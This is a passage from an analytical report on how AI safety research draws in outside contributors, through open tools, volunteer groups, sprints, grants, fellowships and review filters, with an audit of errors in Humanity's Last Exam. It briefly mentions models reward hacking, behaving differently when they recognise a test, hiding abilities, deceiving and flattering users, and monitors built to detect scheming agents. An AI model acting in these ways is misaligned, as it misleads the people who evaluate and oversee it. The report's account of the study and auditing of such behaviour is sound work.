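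Volunteers can become maintainers, but usually someone has to pay them. Matt Fisher joined Arcadia as a volunteer in July 2024 and became its main senior engineer on a paid contract six months later. Another outside contributor to Inspect relied on short-term donations, and asks for another $10,000 to cover the next month in Manifund's *1 month full time contributing software to Inspect*. Meridian Labs, a non-profit that now develops Inspect with AISI, had already based two of its software packages on the contributor's work.

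An organiser can spot many of these problems early in the project's public records. Slower first replies and a growing pile of old bugs suggest that the maintainers are overloaded. If one person does most of the reviews, the project may stall when that person leaves. Counting how many contributors come back for a second change is also useful, because a project can have many one-time contributors and still lack a stable team.

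### EleutherAI's move from volunteers to staff

EleutherAI relied much more on volunteers. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded it in July 2020 as a server on the chat platform Discord, for people who wanted to build an open version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. The paper *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), written by members, describes how the group worked. Anyone could join, and nearly all the discussion was public. A member usually tried an idea alone, recruited others in the chat, and asked for a share of the group's donated computing once the project had a clear scope.

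The volunteers released the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of training text, and the LM Evaluation Harness. They also trained a series of models, ending in early 2022 with GPT-NeoX-20B, which was then the largest English language model that the public could download. Outsiders could follow whole projects, including the negative results that researchers often leave out of papers. Phang and colleagues report that some people with little background in computer science became core contributors or led projects within weeks, though their evidence is anecdotal.

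EleutherAI acknowledges that working in the open had drawbacks. Volunteers lost interest, delivered work late or didn't deliver it at all. Other groups could publish ideas from the chat without giving credit, a risk EleutherAI decided to accept in order to stay open. Members could review a model before releasing it, but couldn't screen every public conversation for information that might help someone cause harm.

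EleutherAI's members wrote 28 papers in about 18 months, but many core members left for jobs or started their own organisations. Leahy and Black founded the alignment company Conjecture. EleutherAI concluded that most contributors couldn't keep doing cutting-edge research while also working forty hours a week. In early 2023 it became a non-profit institute, and more than twenty regular contributors began doing research full-time.

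The institute now has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. Its Discord server is still public, but EleutherAI asks that people who are there to learn about research mainly observe. The server therefore seems to have worked better as a way to find committed researchers than as a permanent substitute for paying them.

EleutherAI ran a mentored summer programme in August 2025, with no budget, to give beginners another way to take part. More than 500 people applied for its 12 projects. EleutherAI accepted 142, and 99 were still active at the end. By the time EleutherAI reviewed the programme, conference workshops had accepted four papers, most of them the participants' first publications. Only one, on reducing false statements by language models, was clearly close to safety. The others dealt with piano music, audio compression and spatial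 understanding in models. An organiser who wants safety research from such a programme should probably choose the projects rather than let the mentors choose them.

### What open weights let outsiders study

EleutherAI began training models because its members wanted to study systems like GPT-3 but couldn't get access to them. With open weights, outsiders can measure a model's internal activity, alter that activity and see how the model's behaviour changes. They can also train the model further to test whether its safeguards survive, though attackers can use the same method to remove them. EleutherAI is working on safeguards that would withstand such tampering. The backdoor competition also depended on open weights.

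The published weights of a finished model don't show how it came to behave as it does. If a model deceives its users, a researcher may want to know when it started to do so and which training examples contributed. That requires earlier versions of the model and a record of the training data used between them. EleutherAI released both with Pythia, a set of models from 2023. A researcher can compare a Pythia model before and after it was trained on a particular stretch of text, or repeat part of the training with some of the text removed.

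But Pythia is far smaller than today's frontier models, and studying it reveals little about the later stages of a lab's training, when the lab rewards models for completing tasks. This can lead to reward hacking. Outsiders without access can't examine the tasks, the rewards or the discarded training runs. They can build an open imitation and study how reward hacking develops there, but only the lab can tell them how closely the imitation resembles the real process.

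EleutherAI says its models have had more than 100 million downloads and have supported research on interpretability and training. Safety research may account for only a small part of those downloads.

### Auditing tools from the labs

Labs have begun to share some of the tools they use to test their own models. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which an AI "auditor" tests another model in invented conversations to look for problems such as deception, flattery and help with harmful requests. According to the release announcement, *Petri*, AISI had already used a version of it to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic has used the tool on every Claude model since then.

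Petri needed major updates within months because models can behave differently when they recognise a test. In January, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) announced 70 new scenarios and changes that make tests harder to recognise. Version 3.0 followed in May. An add-on called Dish can run a test with the instructions and surrounding software the model has in real use. An outside team that kept using the first version could easily have mistaken a model's test behaviour for its normal behaviour.

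With the May release, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs. This should make the results more credible, since Anthropic no longer controls the main test it runs on its own models. It also means that both Petri and Inspect depend on Meridian, whose founder, JJ Allaire, created Inspect. If Meridian lost its funding, many safety teams would be affected at once.

AISI's use of Petri shows that the tool is useful outside Anthropic, but not that outsiders have improved it. The evidence of outside improvement is stronger for Inspect, because METR and individual contributors have added code that others now use.

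### Research sprints and an open list of ideas

Maintaining a tool takes months or years, which rules out many people with full-time jobs. People with less time can join Apart Research's weekend hackathons, also called sprints, in which teams have about 48 hours to carry out a small study and write a report. Promising teams can enter the Studio, where they spend four to six weeks turning their idea into a research proposal. The best teams then join a fellowship of four to six months and try to produce a paper.

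Other organisations can commission a sprint on a subject they care about. METR used Apart to collect hundreds of tasks for testing models and find people to hire. The interpretability company Goodfire had participants try its tools.

By November 2025, Apart had held 45 sprints with more than 5,000 participants, who submitted 485 reports. *How Apart Research would use marginal funding to scale AI safety talent* (JaimeRV, 2025) also lists 105 fellows and 22 peer-reviewed papers, but it doesn't include how many of the reports became papers. If each paper had grown out of a different report, 4.5% of the reports would have become papers. The true figure could be lower, because some papers may have started elsewhere, or higher, because teams can publish without Apart's help.

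The total of 22 papers also seems to be out of date. Apart Research gave that number in its mid-2025 campaign on Manifund, a funding site, after 42 sprints, and gave it again in early 2026, after 55 events. JaimeRV reports that a major conference had accepted another paper in the meantime.

Sprints are cheap compared with the work that follows. Apart estimates that a sprint with at least 300 participants costs $12,500, or at most about $42 each. Supporting a fellow costs about $5,000, and there have been nearly five fellows for every paper, so each paper costs about $24,000, not counting the earlier stages. Participants can gain research experience even if they never publish. At a sprint site in Bogotá, 25 of the 33 people who came on the first day submitted a report, and most had never done AI safety research before, according to *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety*.

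Apart nearly ran out of money in 2025. It sought $954,800 to cover eight staff and other costs for a year, and warned that it might otherwise have to disband the team. Replying to a donor's question, *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*, Apart explained that a fund it had counted on was short of money. It also admitted that it had expanded on the assumption that its income would keep growing. Funders would pay for specific research projects, but few would pay for the general work of bringing people into the field. Apart survived, and had about four full-time staff by November.

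Apart had tried a less intensive approach in 2022 with AI Safety Ideas, a website where anyone could post research ideas or find one to work on. Its developers planned to let users record results for each hypothesis, find collaborators and earn bounties, so that a funder could pay for the answer to a particular question. They knew the site might not attract users. One early reader worried that the listed ideas were too close to the field's existing assumptions to encourage newcomers to suggest different ones, and a developer agreed.

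There is little sign that AI Safety Ideas became an important source of research. JaimeRV's detailed account of Apart's programmes and achievements doesn't mention it. One likely reason is that a list of ideas, unlike a sprint, gives newcomers no deadline, teammates or feedback. An organiser with fifty open questions would probably get more research done by running a weekend sprint on five of them than by posting all fifty on a website.

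## Running grants, fellowships and partnerships with labs

Participants in a weekend sprint lose little if their idea fails, but few people can give up a salary for a year of research on the chance of a prize at the end. Grants, fellowships and research partnerships solve this by paying before or during the work, so the organiser bears the cost if the research leads nowhere.

Paying early also means choosing early. Contest judges read finished work, but a funder reads plans and has to guess which of them will succeed. Under the same assumptions as for contests, with r again the correlation between true quality and reviewers' scores, a funder that accepts the top share p of a large pool can expect

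average quality of funded projects = r × φ(z) / p,

measured in standard deviations above the average application. Here φ is the standard normal density, and z is the cut-off that a share p of the scores exceeds.

For a funder that accepts 7.5% of applications, φ(z)/p is 1.89, so the average funded project is 0.57 standard deviations above the average application if r = 0.3, and 0.94 if r = 0.5. A funder with r = 0.5 could accept 31% of applications and do as well as one with r = 0.3 that accepts 7.5%. As with contests, choosing well matters more than attracting extra applications, but choosing well is probably harder with plans than with finished work.

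### How the Alignment Project chose its projects

AISI's Alignment Project is the best-documented attempt to select alignment research through an open call. It offered £50,000 to £1 million per project, along with computing and advice from AISI's researchers. UK AISI's *How to apply* gives the procedure and the planned dates:

1. The fund opened on 30 July 2025. By 10 September, applicants sent in an eligibility statement and a short expression of interest.
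2. AISI checked each applicant's eligibility and finances, reviewed the proposals against five criteria, and planned to announce a shortlist on 17 September.
3. Each shortlisted applicant worked with a "research sponsor" from AISI for about four weeks, then submitted a full proposal and budget by 15 October.
4. A panel that excluded the sponsors assessed the full proposals. Each funder in the coalition could also score them by its own criteria. AISI planned to announce decisions by 19 November.
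5. Successful applicants signed a standard agreement and were to start within two weeks. They report on milestones, receive their money monthly in arrears, and submit a final report that AISI checks against the agreed outcomes.

The five criteria were relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and capacity. A proposal had to address a clear problem within the fund's scope, with realistic methods and timetable. It had to go beyond small improvements to existing work, promise usable outputs, and come from a team able to deliver them on a reasonable budget.

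Applicants had to pass all five criteria, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). Such a rule can reject many good proposals even when reviewers are usually right. If a good proposal has a 90% chance of passing each criterion and the judgements are independent, it has only a 59% chance of passing all five. Unusual ideas are probably the most likely to be rejected, because it's harder to show that an untried approach is feasible.

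The criteria don't include whether the research would have happened anyway. AISI's Challenge Fund, a smaller scheme that opened in March 2025, did ask for research that would not take place without its money, according to UK AISI's *Grants*. An applicant's answer on this point isn't very reliable, but a fund that doesn't ask can more easily end up paying for work that already had a sponsor.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 applications (at most 12.6%) and funded 60 (59% of the shortlist and at most 7.5% of all applications). The funded projects came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

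The first reading decided the outcome for most applicants. If AISI kept to its timetable, its staff had one week to screen more than 800 proposals, or over 110 a day. Rejected applicants received no individual feedback. This is understandable with so many applications, but the fund wanted to attract economists, mathematicians and others new to alignment, who most need to know why an idea failed. Even one standard sentence naming the criterion the proposal failed would have helped them.

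Shortlisted applicants got much more help. Their sponsors could work with them to narrow the question, improve the methods, identify risks and adjust the budget. AISI kept sponsors off the final panel so that they couldn't argue for proposals they had helped to write. This sensibly guards against favouritism, but sponsors can still make proposals more alike. An economist who spends a month revising a plan with an alignment researcher will probably end up with a more relevant but less unusual project.

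The rules also required a lead applicant to have an employment contract with the host organisation for the length of the grant. This excluded most PhD students and people working alone, though both could take part as collaborators. The two-week start caused trouble for people who did have an employer. A questioner at AISI's webinar pointed out that it left no time to hire researchers, and that any delay would shorten the project. AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly, which is about as long as some universities take to hire somebody.

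Grantees carry some of the financial risk too. Because AISI pays in arrears, a small non-profit has to cover the first month's salaries itself unless AISI agrees to an advance. If a team can't complete its project without a good reason, the funders may stop paying or ask for part of the money back. A university can usually absorb these losses, but a new organisation with no savings may not be able to, even if its idea is better.

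### The people it funded

The winners include accomplished people from other fields. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI systems. They are asking, among other things, what designers could achieve by making a system forget things, which employers can't do with human staff.

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. Current optimisers produce strong models, but it's hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Their method is designed to follow a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training towards an aligned solution instead of a simpler, misaligned one. Silverstein helped develop the method before the grant, so the project resembles the typical success in InnoCentive's contests,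 where a specialist from a nearby field adapted something that already existed.

LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, received a grant for a system with two parts, one that proposes hypotheses and one that checks them. The parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Bengio also sits on the Project's advisory board, which UK AISI describes as guiding the fund's direction and research focus. According to its rules, AISI considers conflicts of interest from the first quality review onwards, but when it announced the award, it didn't mention this one or whether Bengio had any part in the decision.

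### Where the £27 million went

In February 2026, AISI and the government both described the fund's £27 million as "available" for alignment research, but the August version of UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* says the first round awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects. The average grant was about £450,000 if the August wording is right, or less if some of the money was still unspent.

Grant sizes also vary widely. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation in the coalition, is giving four projects $165,000 each for one year, with a possible second year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). If those are Canadian dollars, each project gets roughly £90,000 for the first year, a fifth of the average.

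OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the fund and enough for about twelve grants of average size. It pays for research that it doesn't control because, according to its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, labs are best placed to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing, but have no particular advantage in many kinds of theoretical and exploratory research. That research would matter most if today's methods stopped working on more capable systems. OpenAI also says its money didn't influence the selection process, which is important because a lab has a conflict of interest when it pays for safety research.

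The same announcement helps explain the two descriptions of the £27 million. OpenAI says its grant let AISI fund more already vetted projects "in the current round", so at least some of the money that arrived in February went to the first sixty projects rather than into a reserve for later ones.

AISI had promised a second round, saying in February that applications would open in the summer. By mid-August, its website said, without giving a reason, that applications were closed and that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, although AISI expected to run other academic grant programmes. AISI had encouraged rejected applicants to revise their proposals and try again, but those who had planned to do so no longer had a round to enter.

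One possible reason is that the first round used up the money. Another is that the fund lost the people who ran it. In June 2026, AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and two members of its alignment team, which had run the Alignment Project, helped to found Resolution, a non-profit for alignment research. They said that more of the team would join them. Neither AISI nor Resolution has publicly linked the two events, but the programme gives every shortlisted applicant a month of expert help, which is hard to repeat after losing the people who provide it.

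It's too early to judge the research. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026) acknowledges support from the Alignment Project. The paper concerns attempts to improve a model's behaviour by adding a training stage before the final fine-tuning. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) also funded the work, so the paper doesn't show what AISI's money made possible on its own.

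One paper after seven months does not indicate failure, because the Project recommended that most grants last between six months and two years. The final reports should provide better evidence. AISI could publish a short table of what each team promised and delivered, including failed projects, so that readers could judge the selection process and not just its most successful choices.

### Smaller grants and free computing

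UK AISI's first grant scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, dealt with the institutions around AI systems, such as hospitals, courts and telephone networks. AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* describes the scheme in enough detail to compare it with the Alignment Project.

| | Systemic Safety Grants | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | More than 300 | More than 800 |
| Shortlisted | 82 (at most 27%) | 101 (at most 13%) |
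| Funded | 20 (24% of the shortlist) | 60 (59% of the shortlist) |
| Overall success rate | At most 6.7% | At most 7.5% |
| Size of grant | Up to £200,000 | £50,000 to £1 million |
| Who chose the shortlist? | More than 150 external reviewers | AISI's research sponsors |
| Who assessed the shortlist? | An external expert panel, before AISI's final selection | Expert reviewers and a moderation board |

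The two schemes had nearly the same overall success rate, but the Alignment Project made most of its rejections using a short form. Applicants who reached its shortlist had better than even odds before they began a month of work on a full proposal, so this approach wastes less of applicants' time. But the systemic scheme used many more outside reviewers for the first reading, which should make one institute's view of the field less likely to decide who gets through.

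The twenty systemic projects range from the safety of AI agents that operate computers to training for union members and privacy risks from wearable devices. Only two of them list a university outside the UK. Because the projects cover such different subjects and share at most £4 million, the scheme could start many lines of research but not take any of them very far. UK AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants*, the 2024 launch notice, called the awards exploratory and promised to invite bids for larger projects later. Small grants make most sense with that kind of follow-up, because the funder can decide where to spend more using a team's results after six months, which are better evidence than its proposal.

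Narrowing the call for proposals also makes selection easier. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by frontier labs, runs an AI Safety Fund that asked for proposals on specific subjects, including biosecurity, cybersecurity and the evaluation of AI agents. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists eleven recipients sharing more than $5 million, an average of over $450,000 each. One recipient is building monitors that detect scheming by AI agents without access to the agents' internal workings. Reviewers can compare proposals from a narrow call more easily than they can compare a project on economic theory with one on optimisers, but the funder has to know in advance which subjects are worth funding.

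Labs have also run their own grant schemes. In December 2023, OpenAI announced the $10 million Superalignment Fast Grants, which were meant to complement the research of its Superalignment team, but it dissolved that team in May 2024. The Alignment Project may have had a similar problem when its staff founded Resolution. If a grant outlasts the team that awarded it, the new staff may have little interest in the results. An organiser should therefore name somebody outside the team to follow up the projects if the team breaks up. OpenAI's later gift to the Alignment Project did not need an internal grants team, but the money then depended on AISI's team instead.

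Thinking Machines Lab, a US company, offers computing but no cash. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) describes awards of up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training models further. The company announced the grants in August, shortly after releasing its open-weights Inkling models.

Several of the topics it suggests depend on being able to retrain a model. One concerns skills such as finding software flaws, which help both the people who repair the flaws and the people who exploit them. A researcher could train a model on defensive skills such as sorting bug reports, then measure how much it improved at defence and at attack. If defence improved more, the researcher would still have to check whether the model had failed to learn the attacks or was hiding the ability, and whether a little more training would bring it out. Other topics include safeguards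 that survive retraining, and how narrow training on harmful examples can make a model behave badly in unrelated situations.

Credits probably cost the company less than their face value, and they bring researchers to its product. The company also has a direct interest in what the research finds, because anyone can retrain the models it has released. Credits are useful to a university group that already has funding for salaries, but nearly useless to a person who needs an income.

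### Paying for people and their mentors

A fellowship pays for a person more than for a project. The organiser chooses someone who seems able to do good research, provides a mentor and lets the plan develop. A fellowship can therefore take people with no employer or track record, whom the Alignment Project's rules would have excluded as lead applicants. The number of fellows is limited because each mentor can only look after a few people.

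The OpenAI Safety Fellowship runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*. Applications closed on 3 May, and OpenAI promised to tell successful applicants by 25 July. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing support and mentoring from OpenAI staff. They can work remotely or in Berkeley at Constellation, a non-profit that supports AI safety research. Each fellow should produce a substantial piece of research, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset, by the end of the fellowship.

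OpenAI doesn't require academic credentials, and it invited applications from social scientists and privacy specialists as well as computer scientists. Fellows get credits for using OpenAI's models but no access to its internal systems, so they can't examine how the company trains its models or test unreleased versions. In that respect, they have little advantage over any other outside researcher with the same budget. But they do get regular contact with people who know what OpenAI has already tried, which could save them from repeating it.

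MATS (originally short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is an independent programme whose mentors come from labs, universities and non-profits. The mentors in the Anthropic Fellows Program are Anthropic researchers, and the company has hired some former fellows. A MATS fellow can work under somebody who disagrees with the labs, which is much less likely in a programme run by a lab.

People who run or fund fellowships disagree about whether it is a success when a lab hires a fellow. A talented physicist who joins a lab gets access to models and training methods that no outsider has, and may do more for safety than before. But the lab's managers can then decide what the physicist works on and whether the results are published. This influence may begin during the fellowship, because a fellow who hopes for a job has a reason to choose topics the mentor likes.

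Resolution argues that safety research at AI labs has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental, and that people who join a lab to try something else find it hard to resist more urgent work. Its founders had a reason to argue this, since they were explaining why they had started a new organisation instead of joining a lab, but Irving had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind. If he and his colleagues are right, a fellowship that supplies researchers to the labs adds people to the field but few new ideas.

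The figures on fellowships' results, usually papers and later jobs, mostly come from the programmes themselves. They are also weak evidence of what the programme changed, because a selective programme picks people who would probably have done well without it. An organiser could get a better estimate by asking applicants who narrowly missed a place what they are doing two years later. If, for example, 70% of former fellows worked in AI safety and 60% of the near misses did too, the fellowship probably raised the share by only about ten percentage points. The organiser could use the same survey to compare how many people in each group work at a lab, which would show whether the programme moves people into labs.

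Research partnerships suit established academics, who don't need a mentor but may want colleagues with different expertise. UK AISI has run a rolling call for them, described in its *Academic Engagement*. An academic sends a CV, a list of publications and a 500-word proposal, then works out a project of shared interest with AISI's researchers. Projects usually last four to six months and lead to public results, such as a joint paper, code or a dataset. Money and computing power are available only in some cases.

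Early partners included Sergey Levine of Berkeley, on reducing deception by AI models, and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon, on making models forget dangerous knowledge. Such a partnership requires little from the organiser apart from staff time, and either side can lose interest early without much harm. But because the two sides choose the topic together, it's a poor way to find out what an academic would have worked on without AISI's influence.

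### One grant of $160 million

Coefficient Giving has committed a large sum to a single organisation, unlike a fund that divides its money among sixty winners. In July 2026, Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* reported that Coefficient Giving would give $160 million to Resolution, which was then about a month old. Both organisations have confirmed the figure. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes the grant as its largest ever for AI safety.

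According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the basic grant, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much computing it needs. The extra money therefore rewards growth more than discovery, since neither condition depends on research results.

At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its gift, the full grant is more than four times the Alignment Project's £27 million and would pay for about 265 grants of the Project's average size. Resolution and Coefficient Giving went from their first conversation to a confirmed grant in six weeks. The Alignment Project publicly announced its winners more than five months after its application deadline.

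Part of the difference is that there was no open call. Coefficient Giving usually finds its grantees through its own research, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. It has also simplified its procedures, so a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. In another case, it first talked to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman and twelve days later approved $10 million for an institute to bring top mathematicians into AI safety. This speed is valuable if powerful AI systems are only a few years away. But it also favours people the funder already knows or can easily check, while an open call can find a good proposal from a stranger.

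Resolution makes three arguments for a single large organisation. First, researchers who share a building can exchange ideas every day, whereas separate groups may do so only every six months, which leaves time for only a few exchanges before very capable systems arrive. Second, a large organisation can afford the security that labs may demand before giving it access to unreleased models. Third, it can pay for enough computing to hand much of the research to AI systems, and Resolution expects most of its impact to come from that automated research.

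The last two arguments seem stronger than the first. Frequent contact helps researchers combine ideas, but it can also lead them to make the same mistakes, so extra projects add less, as with similar contest entries. Resolution plans to counter this by giving research directors a lot of freedom over their topics and hiring, although they will all report to Irving. Sixty teams chosen by one panel have no common manager, though they may also share some blind spots.

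Success will also be hard to recognise. Resolution hopes either to give better reasons for confidence that AI systems are aligned or to find obstacles that show why alignment is hard. Either result would be useful, but after several years without a solution, an outsider may struggle to tell whether it has found a real obstacle or its research didn't work. Resolution admits that all its approaches could fail.

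Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training new people for the field in 2024, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It now says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own main constraint is staff time. An organiser who offers a small amount of money will therefore probably attract fewer good researchers than before. Expert advice, model access or a quick decision may attract more.

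Resolution could make the shortage of people worse. It aims to employ 40 to 80 full-time-equivalent staff within two years, and will recruit some of the experienced researchers whom other new organisations need. It doesn't plan to take people who still need a lot of mentoring, and acknowledges that this could leave them with fewer opportunities. The basic grant includes a small budget for funding research elsewhere. Resolution hasn't said whether outsiders can apply for this money, but an open call would suit the team, which has already run one and rejected several hundred applicants who might want to try again.

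## Checking the quality of what comes in

Funders and contest judges need to tell good entries from bad ones, usually quickly. AISI's timetable for the Alignment Project left too little time to read every proposal carefully. An organiser in that position should run the quick checks first and do the slower ones only on the entries that pass.

### From cheap checks to expensive ones

For most calls, a sensible order is:

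1. **Eligibility (seconds).** A form or script confirms that the entrant may take part and that the entry is complete. It will reject a brilliant entry with a missing attachment, so entrants should get a chance to fix small mistakes.
2. **Duplicates (seconds to minutes).** Software compares each entry with earlier ones and with published work, and a person looks at the close matches.
3. **Automatic tests (minutes of computing).** The organiser checks that the code runs, that the attack works or that the data has the right format.
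4. **Scoring by rubric (5 to 10 minutes).** A reader who knows the field in general gives points for a few named qualities, such as a clear claim and a test of it.
5. **Expert review (30 minutes to several hours).** A specialist reads the whole entry and looks for the mistake that would sink it.
6. **Replication (hours to weeks).** Somebody repeats the experiment, or solves the question without seeing the official answer. Most organisers can afford this only for likely winners.
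7. **Appeal (about as long as the disputed check).** Someone who had no part in the rejection looks at a specific error that the entrant points out.

If 800 entries arrive and each needs two experts to spend 30 minutes each on it, reviewing them all takes 800 hours. The organiser would need ten reviewers, each giving 20 hours a week, to finish in four weeks.

With a first filter, one reader spends five minutes scoring each entry (67 hours in all), and only the highest-scoring entries go to the two experts. To estimate how many good entries the filter would lose, we count the best 5% (40 entries) as "good" and assume, as before, that scores and true quality are jointly normal with correlation r.

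| First filter | Total hours | Good entries dropped if r = 0.3 | Good entries dropped if r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the top 400 | 467 | 10 | 3 |
| Keep the top 200 | 267 | 21 | 10 |

The stricter filter saves two thirds of the work, but at r = 0.3 it rejects more than half of the good entries. Choosing 200 entries at random would lose 30 good ones, so the quick reading isn't much better than choosing at random. A second quick reading of every entry would take another 67 hours and keep about four more good entries. Sending 67 more entries to the experts would take the same time and keep about as many.

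These losses are tolerable in a contest with one prize, since the organiser needs only one excellent entry to pass the filter. They matter much more for a fund that wants to support forty projects. In either case, the organiser can test the filter by sending 50 randomly chosen rejects to the experts. If the filter had dropped 21 good entries, the sample would have about a five in six chance of including at least one of them.

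### How the public wrote an exam

A filter can also do harm by favouring bad entries. The best-documented example is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions for testing AI models. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, and the data company Scale AI collected the questions from the public in late 2024. In *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Phan, Gatti and colleagues describe how they built the set.

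The organisers offered $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question was accepted into the exam could also become a co-author of the paper. Most accepted questions therefore earned no money, and co-authorship was probably a large part of why people contributed. Nearly 1,000 people from 50 countries took part, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees.

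According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, each question submitted to the exam was first tested on several leading models. A question with a short exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question passed only if the models did no better than chance. This reduced more than 70,000 submissions to 13,000.

Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored the remaining questions against a rubric and suggested improvements, and the organisers and a second group of experts made the final choice. Each question got one to three reviews of three to five minutes, and reviewers didn't have to verify an answer if that would take more than five minutes. Five minutes is often too short even to understand the official solution to a question meant to be at the limit of human knowledge.

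The exam came out in early 2025 with 3,000 questions, and the organisers then opened a bounty for errors. Under Scale AI's published terms, the first person to report an error got the reward, and the organisers alone decided what counted. Anyone who posted an error publicly was disqualified. The bounty closed on 21 March 2025. In April, the organisers removed the errors that participants had correctly identified, along with questions that a model could answer by searching the web. They replaced some of the removed questions with ones from a reserve and declared the exam final at 2,500 questions.

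### What the audits found

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, audited the chemistry and biology questions without images in Humanity's Last Exam. Its agent searched the literature, and outside experts checked the results. In July 2025, FutureHouse reported that published research directly contradicted 29% of the official answers, plus or minus 3.7 points. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that, across the 321 questions, about 30% of the answers were contradicted, 50% were supported and 20% were open to interpretation.

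One question was to name the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element of which scientists have made only a handful of atoms, so a model that named a naturally occurring gas would have been marked wrong. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, that it may be too reactive to count as noble, and that studies of terrestrial gases don't include it.

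FutureHouse's figure has some weaknesses. The agent behind it is a FutureHouse product, and a conflict with one published paper doesn't prove that an answer is wrong. Phan and colleagues responded in a later version of their paper with their own reviews, in which experts disagreed with 15.4% of the exam's answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The figure for those three subjects rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count against a question. They argued that this rule was closer to FutureHouse's method, and that similar levels of disagreement are normal in expert-level tests.

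The reply explains most of the gap between 18% and 29%, but it doesn't justify including the questions. Physicians may well disagree about a difficult case, but HLE gives credit for exactly one answer, so a question that divides experts is a bad question even if the official answer turns out to be right.

A larger audit came from Alibaba, whose Qwen team develops its own models. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside specialists check each question and answer, and had several models each attempt every question eight times. In-house experts then decided whether each question was sound. If a question was flawed but repairable, two separate teams proposed corrections and the in-house experts settled on a final version. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain.

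One of the wrong answers concerned speculative decoding, in which a fast "draft" model proposes the next piece of text and a "target" model accepts or rejects it. The probability of acceptance is the target's probability for that text divided by the draft's, up to a maximum of 1. The question was what the expected acceptance rate is when both are the same model. The ratio is then 1, so the correct answer is exactly 1. The official answer was "less than 1" because its author had mistaken small numerical differences between two computing routines for a property of the algorithm.

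More than 668 of the 2,500 questions were usable, because some revisions changed only the written explanation, which doesn't affect scores. The test results allow a better estimate. Models gained 30 to 40 percentage points on the questions without images whose wording or answer Zhai and colleagues had changed, and about 8 to 12 points on all questions without images. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones made up roughly a quarter of the questions without images, which is close to FutureHouse's figure.

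| Model | Original HLE | HLE-Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% |

The errors in HLE mattered little for ranking models, since the order didn't change, but they mattered more for its main purpose, which was to measure how far models are from expert level. Some of the gain may be artificial, because models helped to find the errors and propose the repairs, which could have pulled the corrected answers towards what models tend to say.

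The original exam still has its 2,500 questions. The Center for AI Safety makes corrections in a separate version, HLE-Rolling, with help from outside experts, and released an edition on 17 September 2026. Scale Labs describes HLE-Rolling as a replacement for when models reach the original's "noise ceiling", the point where errors in the official answers stop scores from rising. If a fifth of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model would score about 80%. Keeping both versions lets researchers compare new models with old scores, as long as they state which version they used.

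### Why a filter for hard questions collects wrong answers

A model can fail a question because the question is hard or because the official answer is wrong. A rule that keeps only the failures can't tell the two apart. Suppose a share e of submissions have a wrong official answer, and that models never happen to give the same wrong answer. If a share h of the sound questions defeat every model, then

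share of wrong answers after the filter = e / (e + (1 − e) × h).

Suppose that 5% of the 70,000 submissions to HLE had wrong answers. All 3,500 would pass the filter, and they would make up 27% of the 13,000 questions that went to reviewers. An error rate that most organisers would consider acceptable would become more than five times as high before anyone had looked at a question. The 5% figure is only an illustration, but it shows that contributors needn't have been careless to produce the results the audits found.

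The problem gets worse as models improve, because fewer sound questions stump them while questions with wrong answers still get through. In this example, about 14% of the sound questions stumped every model. If better models reduced that to 3%, questions with wrong answers would make up 64% of those that passed. An organiser who repeats HLE's method with the models of late 2026 should therefore expect to spend far more on checking.

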